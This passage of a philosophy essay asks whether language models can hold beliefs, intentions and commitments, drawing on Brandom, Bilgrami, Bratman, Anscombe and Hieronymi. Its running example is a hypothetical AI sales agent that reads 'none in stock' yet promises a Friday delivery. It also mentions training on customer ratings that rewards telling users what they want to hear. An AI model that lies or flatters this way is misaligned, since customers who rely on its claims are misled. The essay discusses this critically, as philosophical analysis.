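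The score also distinguishes an honest mistake from carelessness. An agent that relied on an outdated record would have made the same claim about Friday's delivery, but the manager would mark it as entitled to the claim. An agent that never checked would be committed to the claim without being entitled to it. The same is true of the agent that lied, so the score does not yet distinguish lying from carelessness.

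### Whose score is right?

The customer and the manager disagree about the first turn, and Brandom's account may seem unable to settle the disagreement. He allows that commitments and entitlements are social statuses that people's attitudes create. Suppose the agent is committed only because the customer treats it as committed. Since she can be right or wrong to treat it that way, it seems that someone else must assess her, and another person must assess the assessor, which threatens a regress.

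Part of the worry is that a commitment will turn out to be whatever the latest scorekeeper says it is. Brandom answers this by comparing what different claims rule out. If a thief emptied the shelf overnight, "there is a seal on the shelf" is false, but a clerk who has just read a reliable record may still be entitled to say it. In Brandom's example, a swatch could have been red even if rational beings had never evolved, although nobody would then have been entitled to say so. The agent's claim is therefore about seals and shelves, not anyone's opinion of the agent, and the customer, the manager and the agent could all be wrong about it.

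This reply shows that claims can be objective, but it doesn't stop the regress. A scorekeeping theorist has to add that people assess one another. The customer and the clerk hold each other to their claims, mostly by asking questions, objecting or ceasing to rely on each other. They don't need a final judge outside the practice. But treating someone as committed is already a normative attitude, and Brandom denies that anyone can fully explain such attitudes in non-normative terms. He avoids the regress by taking some normativity for granted, so his account doesn't explain how norms arise from a world without them.

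### Intention and the causes of action

Brandom treats an intention as a commitment to do something (a practical commitment) and a belief as a commitment to a claim (a doxastic commitment). If the agent intends to get a seal to the customer by Friday, it is committed to taking the necessary steps, such as booking a courier, and it can't consistently promise the last seal to someone else. The two kinds of commitment differ in their effect on other people. A customer who accepts that the seal is in stock can repeat the claim on the agent's authority, but the agent's intention to close the sale gives nobody else a reason to close it.

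The two also differ in how the agent can withdraw them. If "it will arrive on Friday" is only a forecast, the agent can withdraw it when it learns more. If it is a promise, new information about the stock may excuse a failure to deliver, but the agent can't cancel the promise on its own, because the customer has a say in whether the agent is released from it.

Intentions also have to move people to act, and it is unclear how a normative standing could do that, since owing a debt does not by itself make anyone pay it. Lance (1998), in *Some Reflections on the Sport of Language*, raises the same difficulty for belief. Two people assert that junk food is bad for you, one because she believes it and the other because he is playing devil's advocate. Each has to meet the same challenges with the same arguments, so their public scores match. But her belief inclines her to avoid junk food, while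 his assertion has no such effect on what he eats. If ascribing beliefs only recorded what people must defend, it would miss this difference, and Lance observes that belief is largely absent from Brandom's main book, *Making It Explicit* (1994).

Lance's solution compares language to a sport instead of a board game. A rook can be wood, plastic or a pattern of electrical impulses in a computer, because only the rules for moving it make it a rook. A football also has a place in the rules, but it must have a certain size and weight or nobody could play with it. Lance thinks beliefs resemble footballs because they have a normative role but must also be physical states that can guide behaviour.

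Brandom has some room to say this too. He distinguishes the commitments someone has from those she acknowledges, and acknowledging a commitment is a state that can cause her to draw conclusions and act. A debtor who knows what she owes, for example, may well go to the bank. Acknowledgement also distinguishes the liar from the careless agent, which the score alone did not. The liar's public claim commits it to there being seals, but it orders more because it acknowledges that the shelf is empty. The careless agent takes the shelf to be full, so its public claim agrees with the rest of its behaviour.

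However, the reply weakens the comparison between a belief and a debt. A person can owe money even if the debt affects nothing she does, but a belief that had no effect on her reasoning or behaviour would hardly be hers. Claim (a) is therefore more plausible as the view that belief essentially includes a normative standing than as the view that belief is only a normative standing.

### Bilgrami's argument

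Akeel Bilgrami bases his argument for a normative account on the nature of commitment. In *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (2010), he says that "belief" and "desire" are ambiguous. A desire to smoke a cigarette may be an urge or a commitment to smoking, which involves thinking that one ought to. A belief that there is a table ahead may be a disposition to behave in certain ways. It may also be a commitment to accepting what follows from it, such as that running hard into the table would hurt, even if the believer has never drawn that conclusion.

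His argument that commitments are not dispositions can be set out in three steps:

1. Someone can have a commitment while lacking the disposition to live up to it.
2. Someone can have a disposition, even a disposition to acquire another disposition, without having any commitment.
3. Commitments are therefore not dispositions.

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) illustrates the first step with someone who admits that he is not doing enough about climate change but is still committed to doing more. If he flew every month and never took the train, we would doubt that he had any disposition to travel by train. He could still be committed to doing more, because failing to meet a standard is not the same as rejecting it. The case of a recovering addict supports the premise even more clearly. She may relapse, hate that she did and ring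 her clinic the next morning, while remaining committed to abstaining throughout.

However, Bilgrami requires anyone with a commitment to be prepared to accept criticism for failing to live up to it and to try to do better. If the traveller agrees with his critics every year but never tries to change, he does not meet this condition. The cases show that a commitment can exist without the disposition to live up to it, but being prepared to respond to criticism looks like a disposition too, so they do not show that a commitment can exist without any disposition.

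The second step is easy to support for ordinary dispositions. An addict may have a strong urge to use a drug without thinking she ought to, and someone who cycles only because he can't afford a car has low-carbon habits without any commitment to protecting the climate. For second-order dispositions, Fleig-Goldstein, following Bilgrami, considers people who are not addicted but would easily become so. They are disposed to acquire a disposition to use drugs, but this does not commit them to using drugs.

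But a critic would identify commitment with a readiness to accept criticism and improve, and a potential addict's vulnerability is quite unlike that. Someone who has left a strict religious community is a better test. When her mother scolds her for working on the sabbath, she still feels ashamed, apologises and resolves to do better, although on reflection she sees nothing wrong with the work. She has the readiness but seems to lack the commitment. A critic could add that a committed person must also be disposed to endorse the standard on reflection, and could keep adding dispositions as new counterexamples appeared.

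Bilgrami replies that second-order dispositions may help to characterise commitments, but that commitments do not reduce to them. Adapting G. E. Moore's "open question" argument about goodness, he points out that someone can list all her dispositions to do something and still sensibly ask whether she ought to do it, whereas it makes no sense to ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. He concludes that "commitment" does not mean any set of dispositions.

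The critic may answer that commitments and dispositions are identical even though the words differ in meaning, as water is identical to H2O. Bilgrami replies with an argument from Gottlob Frege. A person can deny that water is H2O without being irrational, and we can explain this only if "water" has a sense as well as a reference. A person can also deny, without being irrational, that her commitment is a certain set of dispositions, so "commitment" must have a sense too. If that sense expresses a natural property, Moore's question arises again. If it expresses a non-natural property, the attempt to reduce commitments to nature has failed.

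Bilgrami's argument is weakest where it moves from senses to properties. A critic can accept that we think about commitments in normative terms and still hold that a commitment is a complex set of dispositions. The argument gives strong grounds for denying that "commitment" is just another word for a disposition, but weaker grounds for denying that a commitment could turn out to be one.

It also remains to be shown that beliefs are commitments. Bilgrami reads Davidson as taking beliefs to be dispositions to which norms of rationality apply, and he thinks this view doesn't make beliefs normative enough. His example is a woman who sincerely says that her health is fine but behaves anxiously. Bilgrami thinks she has two conflicting beliefs: a commitment to her being healthy and an unacknowledged disposition to behave as if she were ill. If she becomes aware of the anxiety, we can ask her to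 bring her behaviour into line with what she says. But her family would do better to rely on the disposition to predict whether she will book another blood test.

This ambiguity also helps explain how animals and infants can have beliefs. A dog that scratches at the cupboard apparently believes that there is food inside, but nobody can ask it for its reasons. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want", an example in Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?*, makes herself understood long before she can defend a claim. If all belief required taking part in giving and asking for reasons, neither would believe anything. On Bilgrami's distinction, both can have dispositional beliefs, and the child acquires commitments as other people correct her and she learns to respond. The drawback is that claim (a) now applies only to beliefs that are commitments, and an AI system might have dispositional beliefs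 without being committed to anything.

### Whether a language model can undertake a commitment

A language model grasps consequences much better than a parrot does. It can work out that a Friday delivery would let the pump run on Saturday, and it often changes a claim when someone corrects it. Leighton gives the example of a user who asks what Paris is known for, is told about the Louvre and explains that he meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and describes the Texan town. Leighton regards this as genuine participation in linguistic practice, because the model responds to what the user says, repairs the misunderstanding and corrects itself.

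Leighton distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. A system responds to norms if it tracks them and adjusts when it violates one, and training can produce this. It owns norms only if it recognises its claims as its own commitments and itself as answerable for them. If a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and a user corrects it to Canberra, the model may apologise and agree, yet make the same mistake in a new conversation. Leighton takes this to show that the model never really revised a commitment.

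The example is better evidence of missing memory than of missing ownership. A clerk with severe amnesia might also repeat an error she had sincerely corrected the day before. Leighton replies that a memory system would only give the model access to its past words. To own them, it would have to identify its earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as binding and resolve any conflict by defending, revising or retracting what it had said. Leighton describes the lack of ownership as a conceptual matter that better training will not fix, but also limits the argument to current architectures. It is hard to hold both positions, because if the three requirements describe things a system might do, a differently built system might do them.

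Drawing on Brandom, Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that models have no commitments, however capable they are. On this account, models generate candidate moves in the game of reasons, but only humans decide whether an output is correct, bear responsibility for relying on it, and give it practical standing by taking it up. More capable models are more persuasive, so people are more tempted to credit them with commitments.

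For Fenoglio, to undertake a commitment is to have a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences of losing your entitlement. On this view, no behaviour can show that a system has such a position. Fenoglio applies this to experiments in which models described tendencies that training had given them, or detected concepts that researchers had inserted into their internal activity. These results may show that a model can report on its own states, but not that its reports are commitments. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems the necessary position.

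The best reply starts with what keeping a commitment involves for anyone. Suppose a firm gives its sales agent a permanent record of the agent's promises. When the agent learns that the shelf is empty, it tells the customer before she asks, explains why its earlier claim was wrong and searches other branches for a seal. It finds only one and refuses to sell it to a later caller. The next week it uses the same record to avoid repeating the error. It also refuses to retract true claims just because a customer is angry. Brandom and Bilgrami explain commitment largely in terms of accepting consequences, answering challenges and being ready to do better, and the agent seems to do all three. A critic who says that it still doesn't own its commitments needs to explain what ownership adds.

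One possible answer is that the agent must be conscious of itself as bound by a norm, as Leighton requires. This would explain why a perfect record of repair might not be enough, but Brandom's account of scorekeeping does not state this condition. Bilgrami does require people to know their own commitments, because nobody can try to live up to a commitment she doesn't know she has. It is disputed whether an accurate record of its promises would give the agent that kind of knowledge or merely information about itself, for the same reason that ownership is disputed. Fleig-Goldstein tries to avoid the dispute by proposing a behavioural test for commitments.

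Fenoglio can accept everything about the agent's conduct and still deny that it has any standing. This argument is strongest against a model considered in isolation, since no fact about the model alone settles which norms apply to it. But a deployed sales agent can challenge a customer whose order number does not match her description of the pump, and the customer can stop trusting the agent, so each can assess the other to some extent. Fenoglio would answer that the agent's challenge counts only because a human takes it seriously. But a human clerk's challenge also needs someone to take it seriously, and Brandom's social account of commitment applies to the clerk too.

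The clerk still differs from the agent in that she can lose her job or her reputation, while it is unclear who or what would bear a commitment made by the software. Customers could treat the agent as committed, but that alone would not make it so, just as arguing with a parrot would not turn its squawks into assertions. On a scorekeeping view, an agent needs both a practical grasp of what its claims involve and a recognised place among those who hold one another to their claims. Language models have already weakened the case for denying that they have this practical grasp. Whether they have a recognised place depends on how people organise their dealings with them, and improving the models cannot secure it by itself.

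## Whether belief and intention are governed by norms of their own

Brandom's commitments depend on other people keeping score, but many philosophers think that belief is subject to a standard even when nobody does. A castaway who believes that a poisonous berry is safe to eat is mistaken, whether or not anyone ever finds out. On this view, truth is the standard for belief simply because of the kind of state belief is.

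*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea by comparing belief with imagination. A home cook can imagine, falsely, that he is head chef at a French restaurant and there is nothing wrong with his imagining, but if he believes it, his belief is defective because it is false, even if it gives him confidence in the kitchen. Some philosophers make evidence the standard instead of truth. The two standards give different verdicts on the sales agent that relied on an outdated stock record, since its belief was well supported but false.

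A standard of this kind is a constitutive norm, one that a state must be subject to in order to be the kind of state it is. Schnurr (2017), in *The Unruly Mind*, illustrates the idea with tennis. A serve into the net is still a serve, though a bad one, because the rules of serving apply to it; a stroke to which they did not apply would not be a serve. Schnurr doubts that belief works like this. People invented tennis and its rules, whereas belief may be more like boiling, which a liquid can do whatever rules anyone adopts.

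### Three views of the norm of belief

A norm of truth is hard to state. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, discusses the proposal that you ought to believe something if and only if it is true. Bykvist and Hattiangadi objected that this would oblige everyone to be omniscient. The proposal also doesn't forbid false beliefs, since it implies only that nobody has a duty to hold them. Papineau prefers Daniel Whiting's version, on which you *may* believe something if and only if it is true. This forbids false beliefs without requiring anyone to believe every truth. A clerk deciding whether to believe that there are seals in stock can't apply this norm directly, because once she has worked out whether there are any, she already has a belief about it. But the norm can support more practical advice, such as checking the record first.

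Papineau thinks this norm makes sense but binds nobody. In his view, every genuine "ought" about belief comes from moral, personal or perhaps aesthetic value. Doctors ought to find out how to cure diseases, but this is an ordinary moral duty, like the duty to drive carefully. He sees nothing wrong with a false belief when nothing of value is at stake, as with a private opinion about the kings of ancient Assyria.

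On a second view, belief has a constitutive norm, but only in a conceptual sense. Calling a state a belief implies that it is correct if true and incorrect if false, but nothing follows about what anyone ought to do. The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman calls such accounts "mere constitutivist". Papineau's comparison with chess illustrates how a standard can apply without creating an obligation. Moving her queen may be a player's best move, but it doesn't follow that she ought to do it if she doesn't care about winning and a win would badly upset her opponent. Unlike Papineau's view, the conceptual view implies that a state to which the standard did not apply could not be a belief.

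Full normativists think the norm creates a real obligation not to believe what is false or unsupported, even when the error has no bad consequences. Ralph Wedgwood and Paul Boghossian, among others, have defended versions of normativism.

### Wishful thinking, stubborn belief and supposition

Papineau describes a man called John whose family is prone to an untreatable cancer. John has the cancer but feels well, is confident that he does not have it and never takes the simple test for it. His false belief spares him distress and makes no practical difference to anyone. Papineau concludes that John has done nothing wrong. On the conceptual view, John's belief is incorrect and unjustified, but whether he ought to give it up remains open, while a full normativist thinks he ought not to hold the belief.

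Papineau asks how a normativist would weigh this failing against the distress that John avoids. It is hard to say how bad an error about one's own health is once we set aside all its effects. If the failing has no weight, it seems irrelevant to what John ought to do. A normativist can reply that whether to take the test is a question about action, while the norm of belief concerns only what John should think on the evidence he has, so he could remain unsure without any duty to find out. This answers part of the objection, but being unsure would also distress John, and the normativist still has to say why John ought to put up with that.

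Stubborn beliefs are a problem for views that tie belief closely to evidence. Suppose a clerk ignores a supplier's ten late deliveries and insists that the supplier is reliable. She plainly believes it. Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, allows for such cases by requiring only that a believer have the capacity to revise the belief rationally in response to evidence. Other factors can mask a capacity, as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking. The clerk may be too proud to admit that she chose the wrong supplier, and she might quickly change her mind if someone else had chosen it. If no evidence could move her even without pride or social pressure, Flores would deny that her attitude was a belief.

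Whether someone has this capacity is a psychological question, so Papineau could accept Flores's condition without accepting a norm. Flores connects the capacity to norms by adding that its function is to respond rationally to evidence, and that this makes standards of rationality appropriate. Schnurr is more sceptical, arguing that normativist accounts have trouble classifying mental states that depart far from what the evidence supports, and that they condemn some states wrongly and fail to condemn others that they should.

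An assumption made for the sake of argument is the reverse of John's case. The customer's foreman might say, "Suppose the seal comes on Friday. Then we can run the pump on Saturday." His supposition represents the world and supports inferences, as a belief does, but it is not defective if the seal fails to come. Normativists can explain this difference by saying that truth is the standard for belief and not for supposition. But belief and supposition also have different effects, since the foreman would call in his Saturday crew if he believed that the seal was coming, but not if he merely supposed it. Schnurr also thinks that a purely descriptive theory can distinguish belief from other states. The contrast therefore gives normativists one good explanation but does not rule out a causal one.

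### Bratman's norms of intention

Intention also seems to come with standards. Michael Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* treats intentions as parts of larger plans, which people use to coordinate their actions over time and with one another. *Agents and Philosophy*, an online survey, notes that on his account prior intentions constrain later deliberation. Once a clerk has decided to deliver a seal on Friday, she stops asking whether to do it and works out how, and she no longer considers taking Friday off. Intentions can play this role only if they meet three requirements.

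- They must be consistent with her beliefs. If she intends to deliver a seal on Friday while believing that the warehouse will have none until Tuesday, her plan can't succeed unless she is wrong about the warehouse. Anything she builds on it, such as booking a van, is wasted. She need not be sure of success, but she can't sensibly plan on something she believes will not happen.
- They must be consistent with one another. She may *want* to give the last seal to each of two customers. If she *intends* to give it to both, every step towards one delivery undermines the other, even though each plan would be feasible alone.
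- She must settle on means when she needs to. If she believes that the courier has to be booked by noon on Thursday, she can leave the matter open on Monday. If noon passes and she has neither booked it nor given up her plan, her own inaction has defeated her intention.

The three views of belief have counterparts for intention. Papineau's view, extended this way, would be that the clerk has a reason to avoid these failures only because she or somebody else cares about the delivery. On a conceptual view, a person who never took any steps towards a goal, and saw no problem with that, would be wishing for it rather than intending it. A full normativist would say that the clerk is irrational, and ought not to be, even if no one wants the seal.

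Normativists must state the "ought" carefully because some intentions are bad. Suppose the sales agent intends to convince a customer that her order is on its way, and the only means left is to invent a tracking number. It would be absurd to conclude that the agent ought to invent one. The requirement has to apply to the combination of end and means, so that the agent must either take the means or give up the end. The agent would violate it by keeping the end while rejecting the means, but could fully satisfy it by giving up the deception.

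### Hernandez Flowerman's argument about language models

Hernandez Flowerman argues that language models can't have beliefs or intentions if either the conceptual view or full normativism is correct. The argument about belief can be set out in three steps:

1. A state is a belief only if it is subject to a norm of belief.
2. Given the structure of language models, none of their states is subject to such a norm.
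3. Language models therefore have no beliefs.

Papineau would reject the first step, so the argument does not apply to his view. It does apply to the conceptual view, even though that view creates no obligations, because a state that falls outside the standard is still not a belief. A similar argument about intention would be that nothing in a model is subject to requirements such as Bratman's. The conclusion about belief also supports this more directly, because if a model has no beliefs, it has nothing for its plans to be consistent with.

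The argument depends mostly on its second step, which needs a reason why a model's structure should keep the norm from applying. The most obvious candidate is that a language model is built to predict text. Hofweber and colleagues develop this idea. They grant that a model's internal states may represent the world, and ask what would make those states correct or incorrect. During pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to assign probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) that match the text in its training data. Its internal states function properly if they help with this task. A false picture of the world that predicted the text well would function perfectly, so its falsity would not be a defect, and by this standard the picture would not be a belief.

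Hofweber and colleagues think that the argument works, but they apply it only to models that have had no training beyond pre-training. Most models that people talk to have had further training, often with people rating their answers. If the raters favor truthful answers, the training selects internal states partly because they contribute to true answers, and truth can become part of those states' function. The same could happen if a model received information about the world through a camera, or if its developers chose its training text because it is true. The developers' purpose matters, because text that merely happened to be true would not give the model's states a new function.

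Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this reply, which is that people who rate answers reward what they themselves believe, and this may be false. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, observe that training of this kind can make models better at telling users what they want to hear. It therefore matters what the feedback is based on. Suppose one firm trains its sales agent on the star ratings customers give after each conversation. Most customers will give five stars to an agent that says "It will arrive on Friday", whether or not it does, because they rate the conversation before Friday. Another firm checks its agent's statements about stock against a physical count of the shelves and corrects the agent whenever they differ. The second agent's training is directed at the truth about the shelves and doesn't depend on customers' opinions.

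The two agents could have the same architecture. So if "structure" means architecture and a state's standard depends on its function, the second step fails. The argument could be repaired by explaining why no amount of training could give a text predictor's states a new function. It is hard to see what that explanation would be, since many things acquire functions they were not originally designed to have.

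The argument is stronger if full normativism is true. A thermometer that reads five degrees too high is inaccurate by the standard set by its purpose, but nobody thinks it *ought* to have done better. Training an agent on shelf counts may give its states a similar standard of correctness. This could be enough for the conceptual view, which requires only that such a standard apply. Full normativism requires an "ought" that applies to the agent itself, and the firm's purpose in training the agent does not obviously supply one.

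### Coherence norms and the strength of belief

On the related question of coherence, Hofweber and colleagues distinguish irrational systems from arational ones. An irrational system, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, fails to meet the norms of rationality. The norms do not apply to an arational system, such as a toaster. They argue that models with only pre-training are arational, because the text they learn from is full of contradictions and a model that reproduces them performs its task well. People, however, learn from a world that contains no contradictions. Once further training directs a model at the truth, coherence norms apply to it too, because two contradictory beliefs can't both be true.

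Some coherence norms concern how strongly someone believes something. Philosophers call this strength a credence and measure it from 0 to 1. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which is not the same as believing a proposition to some degree. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two by asking the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and adding up the probabilities of every reply that amounts to yes, such as "yes", "sure" and "indeed". They do the same for replies that amount to no. The credence is the share of assent in the total of assent and dissent:

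credence in *p* = assent / (assent + dissent)

Suppose a sales agent is asked whether seals are in stock, and it gives a probability of 0.60 to assenting replies, 0.15 to dissenting ones, and 0.25 to evasions such as "I can't discuss stock levels." The agent's credence is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. Using assent alone would give 0.60, which would count every evasion as doubt.

The formula does not guarantee that credences are coherent. If the agent is asked whether there are *no* seals, it might assent with probability 0.30 and dissent with probability 0.45, which gives a credence of 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. Its credences in the claim and its negation then add up to 1.20, but the rules of probability require them to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues count this as a fault in the model's rationality, not in the measure.

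They use an argument by the philosopher James Joyce to explain why it is a fault. One way to score the inaccuracy of a set of credences is to square each credence's distance from the truth (1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one) and add up the results. A lower score is better.

| Credence in "there are seals" | Credence in "there are no seals" | Inaccuracy if there are seals | Inaccuracy if there are none |
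|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The coherent credences in the second row are more accurate whether or not there are any seals. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate however things turn out. This gives an agent a reason to be coherent only if its goal is accuracy, so it gives no such reason to a model trained only to match text or please customers.

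Even when the norms apply, it is hard to tell how well a model meets them. A model may contradict itself because it has failed to be rational or because it has accurately learned contradictory text. To separate these explanations, Hofweber and his collaborators trained a model on partly artificial data whose coherence they could control. The model's probabilities reflected how incoherent the data was, but existing methods of updating a model's beliefs fell far short of ideal rational revision.

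The credence measure also assumes that the model's answers report what it takes to be true. Hofweber and colleagues say the measure will not work for models that can lie. The agent that read "none in stock" and wrote Friday anyway might give a probability of 0.95 to "yes", and the formula would assign it a high credence that the shelf is full. Measuring the agent's real credence would require other evidence, perhaps from its internal states. Role-play causes the same problem, because a model asked to play a shopkeeper with a full warehouse will also answer "yes".

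The computer scientist Wilder studies belief through decisions instead of answers. He argues that nobody can attribute beliefs without some normative standard, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences could explain any behaviour. Among other conditions, he and his student Khurram Yamin require that a belief sum up all the agent's information about what it does not know. If an observer knows how likely the agent thinks it is that there are seals, learning the actual number on the shelf should not help her predict what the agent will do. Wilder reports that strong models come close to meeting such conditions in simple decision tasks. This is good evidence that their behaviour in those tasks is coherent, but not that they ought to be coherent.

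### Moore's paradox and grasping a norm

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence is not a contradiction, since it often rains without a given person believing it. Someone can also suppose, without absurdity, that it is raining and that she does not believe it. Asserting it is absurd because she presents herself as believing that it is raining and then denies that she does.

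In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models recognise this. They used eleven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. From 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", they made three kinds of sentence: a Moorean one ("…but I don't believe that"), a coherent one ("…but that's okay") and a contradiction ("…but it isn't"). They told each model that someone called Robin had sincerely made the statement, and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models, like people, accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictions least often.

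The models had not simply memorised a string of words. Rewording the Moorean sentences generally did not make them more acceptable. In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from her worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds that she doesn't believe it, which is sensible in that setting. Acceptance of the Moorean sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points when models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they did not. Acceptance of the coherent sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, so the classroom setting had not just made every sentence more acceptable.

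Zheng and colleagues then investigated how the models reached these judgements. They described twelve situations for Robin and asked each model what she would probably say in each. Separately, they gave the model one of her sentences and asked which situations she might be in. If a model judges the sentence by thinking about the speaker, its answers to the two questions should match. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe, but a feeling makes her believe that it is not. Most models answered that she would say it was unsafe and would not say "It is safe, but I don't believe that." Yet when given that sentence, they often chose this situation as a likely one for her to be in. Reasoning before answering made such mismatches more common.

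The models' written reasoning suggests an explanation. When Robin's sentence came with no context, the models rejected it in 70 per cent of the reasoning traces by citing a rule, such as that sincere assertion implies belief, or by naming Moore's paradox. No trace contained reasoning from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert. Zheng and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and that larger commercial models might do better. Their results are still good evidence that these models can state the norm as a fact about sentences and tell when it does not apply, but are less able to work out what it requires of a speaker.

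Understanding a norm is different from being bound by it. A tourist can owe a fine under a parking rule she has never heard of, and a chess commentator who knows every rule has no duty to move a piece. All the questions in the study were about Robin, so a model's answers don't show whether any norm governs its own statements. If the sales agent wrote, "The seal is in stock, but I don't believe that it is," its developers could train it not to write such sentences. Its messages would then make more sense, but it could still tell the customer that the seal was in stock after reading that there were none.

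## Answering for what one believes and intends

If the customer learns that the agent had read "none in stock", she will probably ask why it promised her a seal. She might only want to know what made the system produce that message, as she might ask why a printer jammed. But if she thinks the agent lied, she wants its reasons and expects it to defend them or back down. Many philosophers think that this kind of answerability links having a belief or an intention to being responsible for it.

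### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes this sense from two others. If someone asks a clerk why there will be no seals until Tuesday, she may give evidence ("The supplier's email says so") or a cause ("The lorry broke down"). If someone asks why she rang the supplier, she will normally give her reason for acting ("To get a seal here sooner"), which is the kind of answer Anscombe has in mind.

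A person can reject the question "Why are you doing that?" by saying "I didn't know I was doing that." The question also doesn't apply to involuntary movements, such as the jerk people sometimes make as they fall asleep. But "for no particular reason" is an answer to it. Hieronymi (2008), in *Responsibility for Believing*, quotes Anscombe's comparison with asking how much money someone has in his pocket. "None" answers that question, whereas "I have no pockets" would reject it. Anscombe adds that if "for no particular reason" were the only answer anyone ever gave, there would be no such thing as intentional action.

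An action can be described in many ways, and the question "Why?" may apply under some descriptions but not others. In Anscombe's example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house. If he doesn't know about the poison, he can say why he is pumping but reject the question "Why are you poisoning them?" Hubbs (2013) notes in *Answerability without Answers* that it may still be fair to ask him to justify his ignorance.

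The same test distinguishes the four ways the Friday message could have come about. Suppose a human clerk sent it. If software garbled her words, she can reject "Why did you promise Friday?" because she didn't know the message said so. If she relied on an outdated record, she can answer that question but reject "Why did you tell me something false?" If she never checked, she can also reject that second question, but the customer can then ask why she thought there were any seals, and she will have little to say. If she lied, she can't reject any of these questions.

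In another version of Anscombe's example, the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care and was only doing his job of pumping. Anscombe holds that this reply is not one of the answers that mark an action as intentional. Hieronymi, however, thinks people are answerable for the consequences they foresee as well as those they intend. On her view, a clerk who lies only to close a sale, knowing that the customer's machine will stand idle over the weekend, must answer for that too.

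### Settling a question

Hieronymi holds that Anscombe's question "Why?" applies to a person only if that person has settled whether to act. Others can then sensibly ask for what reasons the person settled it, though there may have been none.

Belief fits the same account. To believe that there are seals in stock is to have settled whether there are, and the reasons for the belief are whatever the believer takes to show that it is true. For Hieronymi, settling the question amounts to no more than having the belief, so people need not consciously deliberate about everything they believe. A rational person who comes to see that her reasons are inadequate will give up the belief.

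Hieronymi then connects answerability to moral responsibility. A person's answers to the questions she has settled show what she takes to be true, important and worth doing, and other people assess this when they resent or admire her. A clerk who decides to close a sale, knowing it will harm the customer, shows how little the customer matters to her.

In *A Social Solution to the Puzzle of Doxastic Responsibility*, Osborne describes three claims that can't all be true. We hold people responsible for their beliefs, responsibility seems to require voluntary control, and nobody seems able to believe things at will. Hieronymi rejects the common assumption that responsibility requires voluntary control.

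She counts an activity as voluntary if people can decide to do it for any reason they think makes it worth doing. Someone can rearrange her furniture to save space, to please her husband or to annoy him. Belief is not voluntary in this sense. Suppose a manager offers the clerk £500 to believe that there are seals in stock. The money makes the belief worth having, but it has no bearing on whether there are any seals, so she can't believe it for the money. She could voluntarily order some seals and put them on the shelf, and she would then believe that there are seals in stock, but her reason for believing it would be the seals in front of her.

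Hieronymi argues that people can't form an intention just because having it would be useful, even though intention seems more voluntary than belief because people can usually decide what to do. In her example, one member of a couple is unhappy that the other has no intention of marrying. The reluctant partner would gladly form the intention to please the other if no wedding had to follow. He can't do so on those terms, because intending to marry means having settled that he will. If responsibility required voluntary control, people would not be responsible for their intentions either, and it would be hard to explain why we judge a deliberate injury so differently from an accident.

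The requirement is more plausible for things outside the mind. A filthy kitchen usually reflects badly on someone only if she made the mess, foresaw it or could have cleared it up. Her beliefs and intentions don't need such a connection to her, because they are part of what people assess when they assess her. She can also change them by thinking again about the world, which Hieronymi calls a form of control, though not a voluntary one.

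Osborne agrees that belief brings its own kind of answerability but prefers not to describe it in terms of control. He also thinks Hieronymi's account leaves out why people owe their reasons *to* one another. On his account, people depend on each other as believers and are entitled to expect certain things as a result. This would explain why the customer, who relied on what the clerk told her, can press the clerk for her reasons in a way that a stranger who overhears them cannot.

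### Attitudes that no reasons support

Shoemaker objects that we are responsible for some attitudes without being answerable for them. His examples include a killer's mother who still cares for her son, and a woman who still cares about an abusive former boyfriend although she believes he doesn't deserve it. According to Hubbs, Shoemaker thinks it only makes sense to demand a justification from someone capable of offering one, and these women have none to offer. Their care still shows who they are, so they are responsible in the attributability sense. Shoemaker develops this idea in his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability her judgement and accountability her regard for others, so she may be responsible in one sense and not in another.

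Hubbs replies that someone can be answerable without having an answer. A petty thief who says "I just felt like it" offers no justification, but he accepts that he stole and that the question is fair. Hubbs points out that people ask "Why?" either to learn someone's reasons or to get her to defend or disavow what she did. The thief can't undo his theft, but he can disavow it by accepting that it was wrong. Similarly, the woman may be unable to stop caring, but she can admit that her care is unjustified. In doing so, she treats her care, unlike a sneeze, as something that calls for a justification.

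A supporter of Shoemaker might say that the thief could have acted differently if he had thought about it, whereas the woman can't reason herself out of caring. Hubbs answers that this makes responsibility depend on control, which Smith and her allies deny. That is a fair reply, but it leaves the standard for answerability rather low. Someone with a phobia of spiders can also admit that his fear is unjustified, and Hubbs counts him as answerable for it. Smith says that people are not morally responsible for genuine phobias. If she is right, admitting that an attitude is unjustified isn't enough to make someone morally responsible for it.

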